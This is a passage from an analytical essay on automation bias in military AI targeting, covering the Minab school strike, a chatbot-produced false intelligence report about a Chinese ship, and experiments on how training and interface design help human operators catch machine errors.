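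The checks were not independent, so having so many of them may reassure planners more than it should. For example, if four independent reviews each caught half of all outdated entries, only about 6% of the errors would get past all four. If all four reviewers read the same entry and looked at the same old image, close to half could get through.

Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones, but the old images alone may have given them reason to doubt it. According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the walls and the playground had appeared, and either nobody looked closely at the school building or the images did not show enough detail.

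Better evidence about the school at Minab was also easy to find with a web search. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The people who needed this evidence apparently had no instruction or reason to look for it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable second source available.

### What Maven contributed

Officials involved in the investigation say that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They could not explain where this expectation came from. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the data is mainly the government's responsibility, but added that users' understanding of such tools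 often differs from the contract.

Former officials who spoke to Albergotti blame people rather than AI. They say the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, so Maven would not have discovered it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report in which officials called new technology an unlikely cause. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

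Even if all of this is true, Maven may still have contributed to the error. A reviewer who believes software has already screened the data has less reason to check it. Suppose one entry in 1,000 is wrong, and a reviewer thinks Maven has caught nine out of ten wrong entries when it has caught none. The reviewer's estimate of the remaining errors is then ten times too low. In the threshold calculation, a mistake of that size cut the detection rate from 84% to 44%.

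The officials' account fits an omission error fairly well. But they were describing colleagues' beliefs after a disaster, when it is convenient to say that people expected the software to catch the mistake. One Pentagon official's remark suggests a simpler form of over-trust. According to the Ukrainian outlet Focus, the official told Bloomberg that they had been confident in their intelligence and that Minab showed one should never be too confident.

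If any part of Minab was a failure that testing had not shown, it was probably this misunderstanding. Testing the software alone would not have exposed it because, according to Palantir, the software was never supposed to catch outdated entries. Testers would have had to put outdated entries in a realistic target list, give the list to Central Command's own staff and see who checked.

Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic model embedded in Maven. Military Times says Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* says Claude did not recommend targets directly, but helped the other parts of the system work together. Ranking could matter even for a target that people had listed years before, because a high rank moves a site into the first day's strikes, when reviewers have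 the most work.

Maven is poor at recognising objects, and critics often cite this. Air Force Times reports Pentagon figures from 2024 of about 60% accuracy for Maven and 84% for human analysts, with Maven falling below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These figures have little bearing on Minab, because the military mostly uses AI recognition to find unknown or moving targets, and the coordinates of the building there were already in a database.

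### Changes to the software since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public sources and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

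Maven still can't correct the main database. When an analyst catches an outdated entry in Maven, the next person who uses the database may still see it, so the separation that hid the 2019 note may persist.

An anonymous person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of outdated entries they catch. The staff who wrongly expected Maven to check for old data would now be partly right, and might check even less themselves. Suppose reviewers working alone would catch 60% of outdated entries. If the software catches half, and reviewers who trust it catch only a fifth of the rest, the total is still 60%.

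### The cargo of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not comment.

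According to the account relayed in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

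Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that officials took a closer look at the report when armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. They then discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had made a mistake. One source called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying.

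The second use of AI probably made the first readers much more likely to accept the claim. Many officers would treat an answer with some care if they could see that it came from a chatbot, but a standard report looks like the work of a trained analyst who has checked the sources. If reports in this format were right 95% of the time and unchecked chatbot claims only 60%, a reader who mistook a chatbot claim for an ordinary report would assume a 5% risk of error when the real risk was 40%.

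Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That describes the analyst well, but not the readers, who apparently did not know that a machine was involved. They trusted their colleague and the report's format. Warning them about AI errors would have done little good unless the report had also included the source of its claim.

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. AI, she said, makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data come from. The secret intercepts may have made this worse, because few readers could look them up and their presence would have made the conclusion seem well supported even if they had nothing to do with the cargo.

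Nobody has publicly explained what prompted the late check. The stakes are a plausible reason, since boarding a Chinese ship could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers, while a delay to verify the cargo would have done little harm. But the stakes were just as high when the report first circulated. The people who had to launch the operation may have been the first who needed to know exactly what evidence supported the claim. If so, the check happened because they had to justify a specific action, and a report that only informed people would not have been checked.

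It also helped that the ship was a single, unusual target and that officials could call back a boarding party at a late stage. The school at Minab was one of more than 1,000 sites that American forces hit in a day, and it looked like an ordinary entry on a list of military buildings.

It is hard to say whether the chatbot's mistake was an unseen failure mode. Chatbots are known to make confident false statements, so this general type of fault was familiar. But CNN could not establish whether the analyst had used a commercial or a government product, let alone whether anyone had tested it on shipping manifests. Experts told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying the output of such tools, even though the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy aimed to give them to about three million people.

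### Approval without time to verify

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington argued that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the information behind it. An officer could then approve every strike, as the rules require, without verifying any of them.

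The witnesses judged the process but did not count errors. To assess their judgment, we need to know how long people had for each target. The most specific public statement comes from Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, in an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

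At 40 hours a week, the older figure is 52 to 104 hours of work per target, and the newer one is about two and a half minutes. Two and a half minutes may not be long enough to find a school's website. But Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he was describing planning. Other people may have reviewed the plans afterwards.

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for Minab than it first seems, because basic checks would have been quick. Ten minutes on each of the 1,000 targets for the first day would have occupied about 21 people for one eight-hour shift. The entry had also been out of date for years, and the United States chose when to start the war. Officials involved in the investigation nevertheless listed the compressed schedule among the causes, and they may be right about how people behaved under the order to prepare an overwhelming attack.

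The witnesses' argument is stronger for targets that appear during a war. According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. A moving launcher may be gone before anyone can consult a second source. The number of people who could pass on an unchecked claim has also grown. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

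### Why these wars give no detection rate

Published accounts of Gaza and Iran give neither the number of errors the machines made nor the number that operators caught. Sorting proposals by whether they were right and what the operator did shows where the information disappears:

| | Operator rejects it | Operator approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal is wrong | A caught error, which rarely becomes public | A mistaken strike, known only if someone investigates |
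| Proposal is right | A false alarm, which looks like a caught error in a log | A correct strike |

The detection rate uses only the two cells in the upper row. An army that logs every click would know how many proposals its operators rejected, but not how many of those were wrong. It also would not know how many approved strikes were mistakes unless it later checked them against evidence the operator did not have.

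It can even be hard to tell which errors involved AI. Readers of the report on the Chinese ship did not know that a chatbot had produced its central claim, and if nobody had looked closely, the mistake would have been recorded as an ordinary intelligence error. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school at Minab as a target and whether a person had verified it. The answer has been hard to get even for this strike, the most closely examined of the war, so outsiders are unlikely to get it for the other 13,000 strikes.

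Civilian deaths are an imperfect measure of how well operators catch the software's errors. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence for advocates' claims that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and his work on early use in Somalia found that harm increased. This is a fair challenge to the advocates, but deaths also depend on how many strikes a military carries out, where, and under what rules. A rise or fall in deaths therefore doesn't show by itself whether operators caught a larger or smaller share of the errors.

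Better records would help, but if errors are rare, measuring how often operators catch them would still take a lot of work. Estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 errors. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, investigators would have to check nearly 10,000 randomly chosen proposals, both approved and rejected, to find that many errors.

This is easier when a system errs more often. If +972's account is right, the Israeli army had already checked a random sample of names and found that about 10% were wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about 30 wrong names. The army could have put those names back into the ordinary queue, without authorising any strikes on them, and counted how many the officers rejected. With 30 errors, the measured rejection rate would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, which is crude but enough to tell a working check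 from a rubber stamp.

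## Trials of training and design changes

Researchers and armed forces have tried to help operators miss fewer of a machine's errors by training crews differently, redesigning displays, and adding people or sources of information. Many of these remedies help with the kind of error that operators practised on. A failure that testing did not show may be of a kind they have never met, which is a much harder test of a remedy.

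Based on the threshold calculation, a remedy could meet the threshold in two ways. It could make operators more suspicious of the machine in general, so that they object on weaker evidence. This works on any error that leaves some sign on the screen, but it also causes more false alarms. Alternatively, it could give operators better evidence, so that errors look less like correct outputs. This requires a source of information that the failure has not affected.

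### Practising with software that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. Software raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs that did not depend on the software. They also had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

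All the students first learned to find faults by hand. The experimenters then warned them that the software could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the software failed to report two of ten faults for half the students and made no mistakes for the other half. In the 100-minute test that followed, it handled nine faults correctly, failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

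| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and practised with silent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault at the first silent alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the fault at the second silent alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

These percentages come from 23 people, so the 80% is probably eight out of ten. Even so, the groups differed widely the first time the alarm failed to sound, and the earlier experiments found that people did worst at the first failure. By the second silent alarm, the groups performed almost equally well. The other students had apparently learned about as much from one real miss as the first group had from practice, but with a weapon the first miss may already have killed someone.

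Practising with silent alarms did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Those who had done so looked at the gauges about a third more often while everything seemed normal, but they checked the software's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the gauges any more closely when no alarm was on.

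The students had learned that one function of the software was unreliable but kept trusting the rest. Bahner and colleagues point out that this is in a way desirable, since calibrated trust should differ from function to function. They advise trainers to include failures of every function. An army can do that for the functions it can list, but it still has to guess how each would fail.

What people learn in training may also fade. In an experiment that tested 45 people a week after training, the differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the test. Those who had trained with software that missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

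### More checking and fewer wrong decisions

The amount of checking a training programme produces can be a poor measure of how well it prevents errors, even though checks are easy to count and errors are rare. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey show why in *Misuse of automation* (2010). They gave 88 students a newer version of the spacecraft task. Half met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, the software gave everyone a wrong one.

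Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the software fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. Seeing an early failure reduced these errors, but there were so few that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points. The groups differed less in how much they checked. Among students who worked through the longer session, those who had seen a failure looked at 97% of the data needed to verify the software's correct diagnoses, and the others looked at 92%.

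Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at everything they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seemed to have gone through the checks without properly taking in what they saw. Judging by a log of their clicks, they would have appeared to be careful operators. Likewise, if an army required its targeters to open three sources before approving a strike, they could open all three without giving the decision any more thought.

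Reichenbach and colleagues had also expected people to become more careless as the number of correct diagnoses increased, but people made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. The session lasted two hours at most, so the result is only weak evidence of how a crew would behave after a system had performed correctly for six months.

Both failures in this experiment were wrong diagnoses, so it shows that encountering one error helps people catch another of the same kind. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These two experiments support that conclusion only if "prevent" means eliminate, because practice with failures clearly reduced errors but left some.

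Studies of pilots provide a better test of whether practice carries over to surprises. Van Paassen (2024) argues that designers can't foresee every context and operators must handle what designers miss, so researchers should study which training helps operators do this. He cites work by Annemarie Landman, whose group published a simulator experiment on this in 2018. Ten pilots practised control problems in an unpredictable and varied order, and ten others practised the same problems in a predictable order. The first group took longer to identify failures during practice but understood and handled a later surprise better.

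That result is encouraging, because the two groups had practised the same failures and differed only in how they encountered them. But the surprise still required knowledge that the pilots had learned in practice, so it tested whether they could recognise a familiar problem when they weren't expecting it. A crew may find nothing familiar in a failure mode they have never seen.

### The Patriot crews after 2003

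The US Army had reason to try this kind of training after the shootdowns of 2003. Its board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for relying on rote drills, and the Defense Science Board recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares (2007) warned in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, a guide for battalion commanders, that just adding the events of 2003 to the scenarios would not be enough, because they were examples of a class of events and others would occur in the next war.

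Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explained in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* how a surprise loses its value in training. Once a strange event enters the training programme, crews rehearse it until it is routine and come to see it as another isolated fault that somebody has found and corrected. Hawley and Mares estimated that trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and start to tailor their actions to it.

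Hawley's team proposed training in two stages. Crews would first master ordinary engagements, in which things are what they appear to be, and then move on to ambiguous ones that call for judgment. The Army's existing entry-level certificate covered only the first stage, and experts on the system told the team that it amounted to a learner's permit.

The second stage takes time that the Army did not give its crews:

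| Job | Preparation before full qualification |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer in charge of a control station | about 8 months |
| US enlisted Patriot operator | about 9 months, including several weeks on maintenance |
| Israeli Patriot officer in the same post | at least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for long-distance flights | 28 to 40 months |

Hawley and colleagues don't claim that the longer programmes are the right length. They compared months of preparation, not errors caught, so their comparison can't show how many more errors operators would catch after an extra year of training. But the controllers and Israeli officers spent much of their time as supervised apprentices, and that work might teach a person what normal traffic looks like.

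The Army also changed the software to make the system safer. The unit that tested the corrected version, Post-Deployment Build 6, in 2006 had completed its training events without meeting the performance goals. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, later reported that the new software had increased some operators' workload and that some operations required more expertise than the Army's training standard.

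After the trial of Build 7, DOT&E judged that Patriot training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements", as it had been in the previous trial. DOT&E later reported that there was no money to fix the problem and that management had accepted the risk to the test assessment. It found the training inadequate again in the Build 8 test, which ended in November 2017, and noted that the same had been true for Builds 6, 6.5 and 7.

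The reports' wording hardly changes over those years, and the public summaries give no figures. The Pentagon classified the DOT&E report that contains the full results of the last test. So outsiders can't tell whether crews were missing the machine's errors or struggling with something else, such as coordinating several launches. These reports also aren't evidence against training for surprises, because they give no sign that the Army ever provided enough of it to test.

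In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 soldiers who work with Patriot as crew members, trainers or evaluators, and asked them to rank eight difficulties by the harm each could do to a mission. The soldiers ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works first and automation bias next to last.

That ranking is weak evidence that automation bias is rare, since people who accept a machine's errors usually don't know they have done so. The warrant officers, the technical specialists, worried about it more than others did. But the top answer is useful for catching failures that testing did not show. A crew that knows how Patriot classifies a track as a missile can ask whether it might have misclassified an odd one, even if nobody has seen that mistake before. Drzymala and colleagues proposed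 seven training measures but did not test them.

### False targets in real work

Airports use a method called threat image projection to keep baggage screeners practising on the job. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener has decided, a message reveals that the item was fictitious. Screeners get feedback that their ordinary work almost never provides, and their employer can measure their detection rate.

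Wolfe's group, whose laboratory experiments showed how often people miss rare targets, tried several ways to make people search for them more carefully. Most failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback on people's answers worked. Afterwards, people kept a better threshold for deciding that a target was present, even through long stretches with few targets and no feedback.

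In the earlier example, the operator who overestimated the system's reliability tenfold caught 44% of its errors. If the army inserted enough false errors to raise that operator's estimate of the error rate to its true level, the operator would catch 84% using the best threshold, but would also question about 790 correct outputs in 5,000 uses, up from 80.

For an unfamiliar error that leaves only a faint sign (a d′ of 1), the detection rate would rise from 4% to 69%, but the operator would also question nearly a third of correct outputs. These figures assume that inserted errors make operators more suspicious of every other kind of error. The spacecraft experiments and the baggage game suggest that this may not happen. Players of the baggage game regularly found common illegal items but still missed the kinds that almost never appeared.

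Trainers cannot insert an unknown failure, because someone has to think of an error before making a false image of it. Operators who practise on a library of 500 false errors might even learn to look for the signs of those 500. An army could test how well the practice carries over to other errors by keeping one type out of the library for a year, then inserting it once and counting how many operators notice. That error would be new to the operators, though its designers would still have imagined it.

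A targeting queue can probably hold false entries safely if the software blocks them from going any further. They are more dangerous on a live air-defence display, because a crew that expects false tracks might dismiss a real missile as one of them. Training data also once reached American warning computers and looked like a Soviet attack. Patriot crews would therefore have to do most of this practice in simulators, where they know that nothing on the screen is real.

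### Machines that show doubt

If operators can't be suspicious of everything, the system could show them when to be. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with 30 flight instructors and a decision aid for ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence in its diagnosis, updated as they flew. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Those who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

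The displayed confidence gave those pilots a reason to doubt particular pieces of advice, which an overall score can't do. This works only if confidence falls when the aid is wrong, but the Air Force's target-recognition software kept reporting high confidence when a new sensor angle made it mostly wrong.

A separate warning for unfamiliar inputs is meant to avoid this problem. A second program, which doesn't rely on the software's own confidence estimate, measures how much each new input differs from those in the tests and raises a flag when the difference passes a set limit. Nobody has to predict what will go wrong, so this is one of the few remedies aimed directly at failures that testing did not show.

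Suppose 250 of 5,000 uses are in untested conditions, where the system fails 2% of the time, and that elsewhere it fails once in 10,000 uses. About 5.5 failures would be expected. If the warning flags 80% of the inputs from untested conditions and 1% of the rest, the crew gets about 250 flags, which are far easier to check thoroughly than 5,000 outputs, and about four of the failures are among them.

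Even when the warning works as designed, about 1.5 failures have no flag. A crew that stops checking unflagged outputs will miss all of these, which is more than the roughly 0.9 failures it would miss if it checked every output and caught 84% of failures.

The warning can also fail without anyone knowing, because a wrong input may look ordinary. A jet that flies like an anti-radiation missile gives a familiar-looking track, and an old database entry for a naval compound looks like any other. The program may also measure the wrong kind of difference. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles could rate pictures of house numbers as more typical than the training photographs. Engineers set the warning's threshold using the unusual examples they already have, so its test coverage has gaps too.

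Operators then face the same situation as in the spacecraft experiment, where an alarm failed to sound. Most of the students who had only heard that this could happen missed the first such fault. A crew with an unfamiliarity warning would need to practice handling failures of the warning as well as failures of the targeting software.

People can also ignore the warnings they get. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and lock out drivers who kept ignoring them. Four months later, regulators opened a new investigation of the system and the update. However, these alerts were about whether drivers were paying attention, and a flag on one output in 20 gives a targeting operator a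 more specific reason to look.

### A second person, a second source, a first opinion

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested whether a second person helps catch automation failures, comparing two-person crews with people working alone in a simple flight simulation. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made both crews and individuals less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged events.

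The experiment counts against adding people without adding information. The two people sat at the same displays, so whatever made one overlook an event could also affect the other, and each may have assumed that the other was checking. The result doesn't rule out adding a second person who has a different radar picture, or one whose only job is to argue that the track is friendly.

Checking worked in the spacecraft task because the gauges were independent of the software and always right, so any student who read them attentively could expose the software's mistake. In the 2008 experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant data during earlier faults, while those who accepted it had looked at 49%. If the gauges and the software had shared a broken sensor, checking the gauges would not have helped. The benefit of training people to check more therefore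 depends on the quality of the second source they check against.

Another safeguard is to have operators record their own judgment before they see the machine's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 199 people, along with two other designs, one that made people wait for the AI's advice and one that gave it only on request. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. Participants liked them less, and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

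A first opinion, which the West Point cadets also had to give, has an advantage against unfamiliar failures because the operator can form it without knowing what kind of mistake the machine might make. But it is of little use if the operator can't do the task unaided, and automation tends to erode that skill. Hawley and colleagues therefore ask whether crews should first learn the job on less automated equipment.

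Independent checks also take time. At Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day, spending two minutes on each would require about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking a random 5% of the targets would take about one person. This would protect few individual targets, but a sudden rise in disagreements between people and the software could reveal that something had changed.

Rules that set a minimum time for each decision are easier to write than to make effective, because people can spend that time waiting instead of looking for contrary evidence. In Wolfe's experiment, penalties for haste slowed participants but did not correct their misses. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had experienced a failure checked more data than the others without taking significantly longer.

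### The price of suspicion

Commanders have a fair objection to nearly all of these training and design changes, because operators who expect errors will also doubt correct advice. In 2003, acting on Patriot's correct advice stopped nine ballistic missiles. Trust also returns slowly. In the spacecraft task, students' trust dropped sharply after one wrong diagnosis, and after 15 correct ones it was still lower than that of students who had seen no failure.

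Raising the detection rate from 44% to 84% also meant questioning about 710 more correct outputs in 5,000 uses. How much that matters depends on whether operators can check the outputs they doubt. If each check against another source takes two minutes, the extra work comes to about 24 hours, which a headquarters planning strikes on fixed buildings can easily spare. A Patriot crew with ten seconds and no other source can only accept or reject the output, so each added doubt about a real missile increases the risk that the crew will hold fire and be hit.

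Staff who approve planned strikes may already be somewhat wary, as the Israeli personnel were until they saw more of the basis for a recommendation. Further warnings might mostly lead them to reject sound recommendations.

Hawley and colleagues favour teaching crews where a system is unreliable, so that crews continue to trust it elsewhere. Crews would learn how reliable the system is likely to be, what causes its errors and in which situations they occur. Testers would therefore have to push the system beyond the conditions in which it performs well, and developers would have to be "brutally honest" about the results. Even then, Hawley and colleagues are not sure that well-prepared operators could tell in combat when to trust the system and when not to. Trainers could not teach crews about weaknesses in conditions that nobody tested, and could only tell them where the testing stopped.
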